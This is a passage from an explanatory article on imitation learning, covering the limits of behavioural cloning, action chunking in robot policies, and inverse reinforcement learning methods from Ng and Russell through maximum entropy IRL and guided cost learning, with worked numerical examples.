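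This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own, and with a smooth, predictable demonstrator. The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well fails in at least one of the two systems.

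In a simulation of such a system, the clones made smaller errors at first than zero or random control signals did, but larger errors by the end. The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment, but it describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a walking robot that also had continuous actions, and its clones did not get worse in longer runs.

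Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways around the result for stable systems. Plain cloning is safe when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Cloning can also be safe with less smooth policies, such as diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, or policies that choose several actions at once (action chunking). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking limits the growth of errors in stable systems. For less stable systems, it recommends adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording so that the data include recoveries, which was also the purpose of Pomerleau's shifted images.

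### Why robots commit to several actions at once

Nearly every large robot policy now uses action chunking, but researchers disagree about why it helps. The usual explanation is that a robot that chooses several actions at once makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They made a robot choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It made as many decisions as a robot without chunking, yet did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks.

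Old observations help partly because, in the recordings, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. Lazzati and colleagues also credit reduced compounding error and an averaging effect, which arises because a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different delays.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the demonstrator. People rely on memory and on information that the robot lacks, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. The researchers compared robots trained on demonstrators that remembered the past with robots trained on demonstrators that used only the current state. Robots trained on demonstrators without memory generally did best when they chose a new action at every step. Compounding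 errors mattered too, but much less in their tests. Even when the demonstrators had memory, long chunks of actions no longer helped once the policy received a long enough history.

### When more information makes a clone worse

A longer history can also mislead a policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so it predicts braking almost perfectly. A clone can learn to brake when the light is on, but because only braking turns the light on, it never starts to brake. With the dashboard covered, the clone has to respond to a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

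This happened in an experiment that De Haan and colleagues cite, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than a clone that didn't. But when the two drove, the clone without the path went almost twice as far, needed fewer than half as many interventions and had about half as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot. Choosing between them by accuracy on recordings held back from training, the usual check in supervised learning, would have meant choosing the worse driver.

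In the most common version, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem, the policy repeats its previous action. Pomerleau had guarded against something similar in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs was the road's brightness relative to its surroundings. This rarely changes between two images, so the network could have copied the input straight to its output. Pomerleau therefore fed the input random values early in training.

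De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. Because n inputs allow 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, they train a single network that works with any set by hiding the other inputs, and then search for the right set. They can ask the demonstrator about states where the candidate policies disagree, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Alternatively, the agent can try out the candidates and compare their returns, but that requires the reward function that cloning was supposed to avoid.

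Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In these experiments the learner could observe everything that influenced the action, so ordinary cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data from a demonstrator who visits every situation. They see the failure as another case of the learner reaching states that the data don't cover. Both sides agree that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if a hidden cause influenced the action. Zeng and colleagues argue that hidden causes are unavoidable in recordings of people, because a camera doesn't capture their memories and preferences.

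Researchers are still working on this problem. *GABRIL* (2025) uses demonstrators' gaze as well as their actions, with the gaze data steering the network away from irrelevant parts of the image.

### Cloning at scale

The largest robot policies of 2026 are still trained with the objective described at the start of this section. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model that learns to predict a demonstrator's next chunk of actions from camera images and a written instruction. The first stage of training used more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with portable grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices. Another AI model took about two weeks to write descriptions of what changed in each clip.

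Xiaomi's researchers trained versions of the model on different shares of a 20,000-hour subset and found that more data made the predicted actions more accurate. Increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters helped less. The models with lower prediction error also did better on real robots in unfamiliar rooms, although low error does not guarantee success, as the driving example shows. On four difficult manual tasks, with less than ten hours of extra data per task on average, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, it set a record with a success rate of just over 57%.

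*RDGen* (2026) cites two other robot models, GEN-0 and GEN-1, as evidence that performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. More data leaves smaller gaps, since a collection from thousands of rooms includes many more slips and recoveries than one from a single laboratory.

Language models also learn by behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers by minimising the same loss L. When the model writes its own answer, it continues from its own words rather than the demonstrator's, so an early error can lead it into text unlike any in the training data.

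Copying text is still easier than copying steering in two ways. Tokens are discrete, so the model can match them exactly and the exponential result does not apply. The model also uses the same parameters for every token, which is one of the conditions for Foster and colleagues' guarantee. In their small text-generation experiments, imitation quality mostly did not depend on length, though the pattern was less clear than for the walking robot and the Atari game.

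### What copying cannot supply

All these guarantees compare the clone with the demonstrator, who may be bad at the task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even perfect imitation reproduces what the demonstrator did, which may differ from what the demonstrator was trying to do. A clone can outdo its demonstrator to a limited extent by averaging out random mistakes. If a driver takes the correct turning nine times out of ten, a clone that always chooses the most frequent action takes it every time, but it cannot discover a better route that the driver never used.

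Labels can help when the demonstrations vary in quality. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a general-purpose robot model whose training data, The Decoder reports, include slow and failed attempts labelled as such. The model can then learn from poor attempts without treating them as examples of good work. It folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes as well as specialist models that the company had improved with reinforcement learning. But the labels add information about which behaviour is good that the demonstrated actions alone don't contain.

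Copying is also harder when the demonstrator's body differs from the agent's. Xiaomi's recordings showed the movements of handheld grippers, so the company needed about 10,000 more hours of data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots, to adapt the model to robot arms and ordinary instructions. Data from many kinds of robot can reduce this work. According to The Decoder, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial two-armed robot, although nobody had recorded any folding data for that robot.

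Collecting more recordings helps less when the demonstrator has knowledge that the agent lacks. Suppose a person looks up a date in a reference book before writing an answer, and the training example contains only the answer. A language model that copies it learns to state a date even when it has no way to determine the right one. To avoid this, the model would need access to the same book, or examples in which the demonstrator admits to not knowing.

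A clone also has no representation of the goal to guide it when circumstances change. If the owner of the nine-cell room moves the charger to the bottom-right corner, a robot that has copied "up, up, right, right" still goes to the top right. The demonstrator would walk straight to the new position, because they chose the original route only to reach the charger.

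## Can a reward be worked out from behaviour?

If the robot in the nine-cell room had worked out that the demonstrator wanted to reach the charger, it could have planned a new route after the owner moved the charger. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998. LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, lists several of his motives. One is that scientists can't look up a person's or animal's reward function, so they have to infer it from behaviour. Another is that a machine that learns from a demonstrator might learn the task better if it first works out the demonstrator's reward.

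Ng and Russell (2000) argued in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward describes a task more briefly than a policy does. In the nine-cell room, a policy needs an action for each of the eight cells without the charger, while the reward is a single number attached to the charger. In a ten by ten room, the policy needs 99 actions and the reward is still one number. A new wall can change the best action in many cells without changing the reward. However, a robot given only the reward has to plan its own route, which a clone never does.

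### Which rewards fit a policy?

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The reward R(s) depends only on the state. To simplify the notation, relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes a₁ in every state. P_a1 is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with one row for each starting state, and R and V are lists of the rewards and values of all the states. The values under the observed policy satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, so

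V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward R(s), so they differ only in where they lead. As Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show, a₁ is therefore optimal exactly when P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

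In words, the observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, assuming the demonstrator carries on as usual afterwards.

Suppose a robot can be in only two places, a hallway and a dock. At each step, action a₁ takes it to the dock or keeps it there, and action a₂ does the same for the hallway. The robot always chooses a₁. Multiplying out the matrices reduces the condition to R(dock) − R(hallway) ≥ 0, whatever the discount factor. Rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the hallway fit, but so do 5 and −3, or 0 and 0.

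A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in any environment, because every policy then earns the same and so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the rule as a preference for rewards that separate the observed action clearly from the next best one, and for small, simple rewards. As a formula, the method maximises

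Σ [Q(s, a₁) − the largest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over all the states. The reward must also satisfy the condition above, and no R(s) may exceed a fixed size, since otherwise the method could widen the gaps forever by multiplying everything by a larger number. The weight λ sets how strongly the method prefers rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

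In the two-place example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

1.8 × [R(dock) − R(hallway)] − λ × [|R(dock)| + |R(hallway)|]

If λ is below 1.8, the answer is 1 for the dock and −1 for the hallway. Above 1.8, the answer is again zero everywhere. The robot's behaviour fits 1 and 0 just as well as 1 and −1, so the choice between them comes only from the rule.

Ng and Russell tested their methods on a small grid with a reward in only one state, where a larger λ produced a simpler estimate. They also tested them on continuous problems, including the mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. For the more realistic case where the observer has only some recordings, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. Their program chose weights, found the best policy for them, compared it with the demonstrator's, and repeated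 this with new weights.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned a loop of this kind into a method with a guarantee. Both could drive, but neither believed they could write down how much a safe following distance should count against speed or a preferred lane. They sought a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even if nobody identifies that reward.

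They assumed that the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features between 0 and 1 that the designer supplies, and w is an unknown list of weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. A policy π has feature expectations

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and its expected return is w·μ(π). This is the calculation behind successor features, except that Barreto and colleagues' agent receives the weights and this one doesn't. The algorithm works as follows:

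1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the recordings. Pick any starting policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.)
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
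4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

A made-up driving example has two features, being in the right-hand lane and touching another car. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is always 1 has a discounted total of 10.

| Policy | Right lane | Touching another car |
|---|---|---|
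| Demonstrator: keeps right, pulls out to pass | 6 | 0 |
| Starting policy: stays in the left lane | 0 | 1 |
| After round one: never leaves the right lane | 10 | 6 |
| After round two: keeps right, pulls out to pass | 6.1 | 0 |

In round one, the weights that most favour the demonstrator over the starting policy are proportional to the difference between their totals, (6, −1). The right lane counts six times as much as contact, so the best policy stays in the right lane and hits whatever is in its way. In round two, the weights are proportional to (1, −2), which gives the demonstrator a score of 6 and both earlier policies a score of −2. The best policy now pulls out to pass. Its totals are within 0.1 of the demonstrator's, so with ε = 0.1 the loop stops.

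The guarantee follows from one line of algebra. For any weights w in the class,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The double bars stand for length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a list of numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1 has length at most 1. If the demonstrator's real weights were 0.3 and −0.7, the demonstrator's return would be 1.8 and the learner's 1.83. With weights of 0.9 and −0.1, the returns would be 5.4 and 5.49. Under the second set of weights, staying in the right lane and hitting cars would give a return of 8.4, so the demonstrator was driving badly by their own standard, and the learner drives about as badly.

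The loop produces a list of policies. For any reward in the class, at least one of them comes within ε of the demonstrator, but which one may depend on the reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or a program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's. These averages can match even when no single run resembles the demonstrator's. For example, a driver might spend half of every trip in each lane, while the mixture spends half its trips entirely in one lane and half entirely in the other. Maximum entropy methods, described in the next section, give a principled way to choose among behaviours with matching totals.

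Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With k features and a probability δ of failure, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,750 recordings. The formula covers the worst case, but a single recording was enough in their driving experiment. The number needed depends on how many features there are, not on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

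### A grid and a highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions, chosen at random, gave rewards. Each feature recorded whether the agent was in a particular region. 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

With only a few demonstrations, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance. A program that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. Two others, which learned one rule for acting in each region, never caught up, because the best action varies within a region. The comparison favours IRL because the learner knew the transition probabilities and could plan with them, while the copying programs used only the recordings. The researchers had also built the true reward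 from the features, so the features matched it exactly.

The highway test had no true reward. In a simulator, a car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features described which lane or shoulder the car was in and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers picked a policy by looking at the results. The table gives shares of driving time and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

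| Style | Colliding: person | Colliding: learner | Right lane: person | Right lane: learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right shoulder, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
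| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced each style recognisably, and the signs of the weights mostly make sense. In the last row, the driver didn't care about collisions, and the collision weight is close to zero. But Abbeel and Ng could judge the result only by comparing totals and watching videos, and their theory gives no guarantees about the weights themselves.

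### Learning to plan on new maps

A robot that crosses open country usually plans with a cost map, which assigns a cost to every patch of ground, and takes the route with the lowest total cost. Engineers set these costs by hand and adjust them after watching the robot. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the costs from routes that a person had drawn. They wanted costs that would work on new maps with different starting points and goals. They thought it was too strict to require a policy to match the demonstrator's feature totals, because a policy that matches them is nearly as good as the demonstrator under every weighting of the features.

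Their method finds weights under which the person's route beats every other route by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. In the simplest version, the margin is the number of cells on the other route that the person did not visit. Suppose the person's route crosses ten road cells at a cost of 1 each, and a shortcut crosses two of the same road cells and four cells of grass. The person did not visit the four grass cells, so the shortcut must cost at least 10 + 4 = 14, and each grass cell must cost at least 3. Without the margin, a grass cost of 2 would be enough, and the two routes would tie. The margin also rules out setting every cost to zero, since all routes would then tie. Real demonstrations are rarely consistent enough to meet every margin, so the method allows violations at a penalty.

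Checking every possible route would take too long, so the program artificially lowers the penalty for cells off the person's route, uses a fast route planner to find the best route on the altered map, and compares that route's features with those of the person's route. If the planner's route contains more grass, the program raises the penalty for grass and repeats the process.

In one experiment, the program learned from a single drawn route either to follow roads or to stay hidden among trees, depending on the route, and it did the same in another part of the satellite image. In another, Ratliff and colleagues used laser measurements from a helicopter to compare the method with behavioural cloning. The clone predicted the next step correctly 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete routes were poor. They also had a person label areas as low, medium or high cost. The resulting maps were plausible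 but gave worse routes than the learned costs, even though the person had already seen the program's maps. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz extended this work in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008) and tested it on a large outdoor robot over more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Feature matching makes the learner perform about as well as the demonstrator, no better and no worse, so a learner that watches a bad driver will drive badly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) let the learner do better than the demonstrator by also asking the designer whether each feature is good or bad. They defined every feature so that more of it is better, which means the weights can't be negative, and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

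They then treated learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The result v* is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could answer with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player chooses first.

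Sometimes v* is positive. Suppose a careless demonstrator has totals of 6 for the right lane and −1 for contact with other cars, with contact now written as a negative number. A policy with totals of 7 and 0 is 1 higher than the demonstrator on each feature, so it earns exactly 1 more whatever the weights.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight from the features on which that policy does well relative to the demonstrator to those on which it does worse, and repeats. The final policy picks at random among all the policies found. The number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire later showed how to write the problem as a linear programme.

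Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding contact and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
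| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so the bad demonstrator's recording contributed nothing visible to the result. The good driving came from the designer's statement that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the method will optimise for the wrong thing even when the demonstrator does the right thing. It also can't learn a task in which the demonstrator wants to hit cars. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure of the sign. If the designer does this for every feature, v* becomes zero and the method goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

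### What the helicopters learned

Stanford's model helicopters are the best-known success of apprenticeship learning, but the learned reward contributed less than the name suggests. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had a pilot fly a 13-pound competition helicopter and used the recordings to learn how it responds to its controls. Five minutes of upright flight gave them enough data for the flips and rolls. They then needed a reward that balanced 24 features, including squared errors in position and orientation and sudden changes in the controls.

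They ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the pilot's flight to find the weights. Many of the intermediate weights were unsafe to fly, because they may put far too little emphasis on something important, as happened with the second policy in the driving example. The researchers therefore compared the features of their controller's flight with those of the pilot's and adjusted the weights by hand. They spent about an hour choosing the weights for the flip. The helicopter then performed a forward flip and a sideways roll, both at low speed, and two kinds of funnel (a steeply tilted sideways circle). No autonomous helicopter had completed any of these four manoeuvres before, although an earlier one had rolled while flying forward.

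The later system learned a target path rather than weights. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, recorded about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept roughly the best five. None was perfect, but the pilot's mistakes differed from one attempt to the next. The program treated each attempt as a noisy version of a single intended flight, faster in some places and slower in others, and estimated that flight. Averaging the attempts directly would not have worked, because they were not aligned in time and the result might be a path that no helicopter can fly.

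The aligned recordings also improved the model of the helicopter, whose predictions of vertical acceleration had been wrong by up to 3g in some manoeuvres. The reward only penalised departures from the estimated path, and the researchers found that many choices of weights worked. The helicopters flew loops, complete airshows and landings with the engine's power off, often better than the pilot. They also performed "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, after demonstrations of only in-place flips.

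These flights are strong evidence that demonstrations can replace a hand-written description of a difficult movement. They are weaker evidence that rewards can be inferred, because a person set the weights in 2006 and the 2010 flights relied mostly on a target path. A target path also suits an empty sky better than a highway, where the traffic is different every time.

### Who writes the features?

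All these methods, except the simplest version of Ng and Russell's, start with a hand-written list of features. An obvious objection is that the designer now has to specify the features instead of the reward.

Abbeel and Ng would reply that most drivers can list what matters on a highway, but hardly anyone can give the exact trade-offs, which the demonstrations supply. Their driving experiment supports this, because the same list of 15 features worked for both careful driving and ramming. Ge's slides, also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a four-legged robot whose reward combined 25 features. People labelled about 20 good footholds and the best path for the body on a simple practice board. The robot then used the learned weights to plan routes across new terrain, including stairs.

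The reply assumes that the list of features is complete. The highway features record only the nearest car in the learner's own lane, so no weights could reward keeping away from a car in the next lane. If the demonstrator did keep away, the algorithm would have to ignore that or attribute it to something on the list. As with successor features, the guarantee weakens as the gap between the true reward and the closest expressible one grows, so it is weak if the list leaves out pedestrians.

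A designer can avoid leaving anything out by giving every state its own feature, so that any reward on states can be expressed. In the 128 by 128 grid this would mean 16,384 features instead of 64, and Abbeel and Ng's formula would then require more than 400 times as many demonstrations. The reward would also no longer transfer, because a recording gives no direct evidence about the reward in cells the demonstrator never entered. Later researchers used neural networks to learn the reward from raw observations, as The Gradient describes. This removes the need for a hand-written list of features, but many more rewards then fit the same recordings.

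The choice of features also determines whether the robot in the nine-cell room finds its charger after the owner moves it. If the only feature is "at the charger", the robot learns a reward for being at the charger and goes to its new position. If the only feature is "in the top-right cell", the robot goes to an empty corner, as the clone did. With both features, the original recording fits either explanation, and the robot would need to see a demonstration with the charger somewhere else to tell them apart.

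## How do probabilistic and adversarial methods choose among rewards that fit?

Ng and Russell added a rule to choose among the rewards that fit a demonstration, and Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice by matching feature expectations. Probabilistic methods instead model the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks good actions. An observer can then compare rewards by how probable each one makes the demonstration.

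### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every possible reward function a probability. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), which expresses beliefs about the reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrator's actions under a given reward R, and it is higher for actions with a higher value:

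P(a | s, R) is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a))

Here Q* is the optimal Q for the reward R, and α expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the recording:

P(R | recording) is proportional to P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose an observer knows that the charger in the nine-cell room is in the top-right or bottom-right corner, and considers both equally likely. A person steers the robot up from its start in the bottom-left corner. With γ = 0.9 and α = 10, someone heading for the top right makes this move 34% of the time, and someone heading for the bottom right 9%. The probability that the charger is in the top right therefore rises from 50% to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09), or about 79%. A second move up raises it to about 95%. If α were 1, for a much less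 reliable demonstrator, the first move would raise it only to 53%.

A reward of zero everywhere fitted any behaviour in Ng and Russell's analysis. Here it makes all four moves equally likely, so the first move up has a probability of 25%, compared with 34% under the correct reward.

Designers can use the prior to add what they know about the task. A designer who expects most states to have no reward can choose a prior concentrated near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the demonstrator's whole policy is known and optimal, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under one such prior. That method's penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that rewards are usually near zero.

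The agent has to act even when several rewards remain possible. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward, because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. But averaging can hide serious disagreement among the possible rewards. If crossing the carpet is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, its mean reward is 0, and the robot treats the carpet like bare floor.

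Calculating the posterior for every reward function would take too long, so their program takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it changes the reward slightly, updates the policy if the old one is no longer optimal, and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new reward is. The rewards it visits gradually approximate the posterior. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method estimated rewards more accurately and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's, even though the demonstrators were imperfect. The method is hard to scale up, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

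### Probabilities for whole paths

A likelihood that treats each decision separately can favour one route over another that is equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good routes between two places. Route 3 branches off at the first fork, while routes 1 and 2 separate at a later one. An action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at each fork, so route 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip the forks come in a different order, and the probabilities change.

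Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to complete paths instead. If transitions are deterministic,

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three paths with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Paths with equal rewards always have equal probabilities, wherever the forks are.

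The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues considered all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average feature totals and chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as that constraint allows. If f(path) lists a path's feature totals and the reward is w·f(path), that distribution has the form above.

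To learn the weights w, a program makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The logarithm of a path's probability is

log P(path) = w·f(path) − log Z

The slope of the first term with respect to w is f(path). Differentiating Z multiplies each exponential in the sum by that path's features, and dividing by Z turns the exponentials back into probabilities. The slope of log Z is therefore Σ P(path) f(path), the feature totals that the model expects. Averaging over the recordings gives

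gradient = demonstrated features − expected features

Suppose the only feature is miles of motorway, the three paths have 2, 1 and 0 miles, and w is 1. The model's expected motorway distance is about 1.58 miles. If the recorded trips average 1.8 miles, the gradient is about 0.22, so the program raises w. At w = 1.72 the expected distance is also 1.8 miles, and learning stops. If every recorded trip had used the two-mile path, w would keep growing, because no finite weight rules out the other paths completely. The program would then need a limit or a penalty on large weights.

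The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the program can't list them all. Instead, it works backwards from the end of the paths to calculate each state's contribution to Z. These contributions give the probability of each action. The program then works forwards to calculate how often the model visits each state.

### When outcomes depend on chance

When transitions are random, the demonstrator chooses actions but not outcomes. The 2008 paper offered an approximation that weights each path by exp(reward) times the probability of each transition along it. This can give gambles too much weight. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 or −3 with equal chance, for an average of 0. The safe action has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the gamble has a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 79% of the time.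 If a sensible person declines the gamble, an observer using this model will infer the wrong reward.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action, given its current state. It leads to a softened Bellman equation:

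Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The causal version averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, so the gamble's weight drops to e⁰ = 1 and the model gives the safe action a probability of 73%. The causal and original versions are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

### Predicting taxi routes

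A road network is close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

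Twenty-two features described each route's road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under that model's learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
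| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points, although the differences were statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer in estimating probabilities, where it typically assigned a driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. These estimates can also help predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

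Barnes and colleagues later applied IRL to 110 million trips from Google Maps, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the method improved route quality by 16% to 24%, and they know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

### Neural networks and real robots

The taxi model relied on a detailed database of road features. For robots that handle objects, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used a neural network that calculates a cost, the negative of a reward, directly from the robot's state. The difficulty was Z, because a program cannot add up every possible movement of a robot arm. They estimated it from samples:

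Z ≈ the average of exp(reward of the path) / q(path)

Here q(path) is the probability of drawing that path, and dividing by it stops frequently sampled paths from counting too much. If a program samples the three paths from the earlier example equally often, the ratios are 22.2, 8.2 and 3.0, which average to 11.1, the correct Z. But if it draws the best path only once in a thousand tries, most small samples will leave out that path and the two thirds of Z it contributes.

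Finn and colleagues therefore improved the sampler along with the reward. The robot tries some movements, and a program uses them and the demonstrations to adjust the reward. Reinforcement learning then improves the robot's policy under the new reward, and that policy produces the next samples. Earlier methods typically had to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment.

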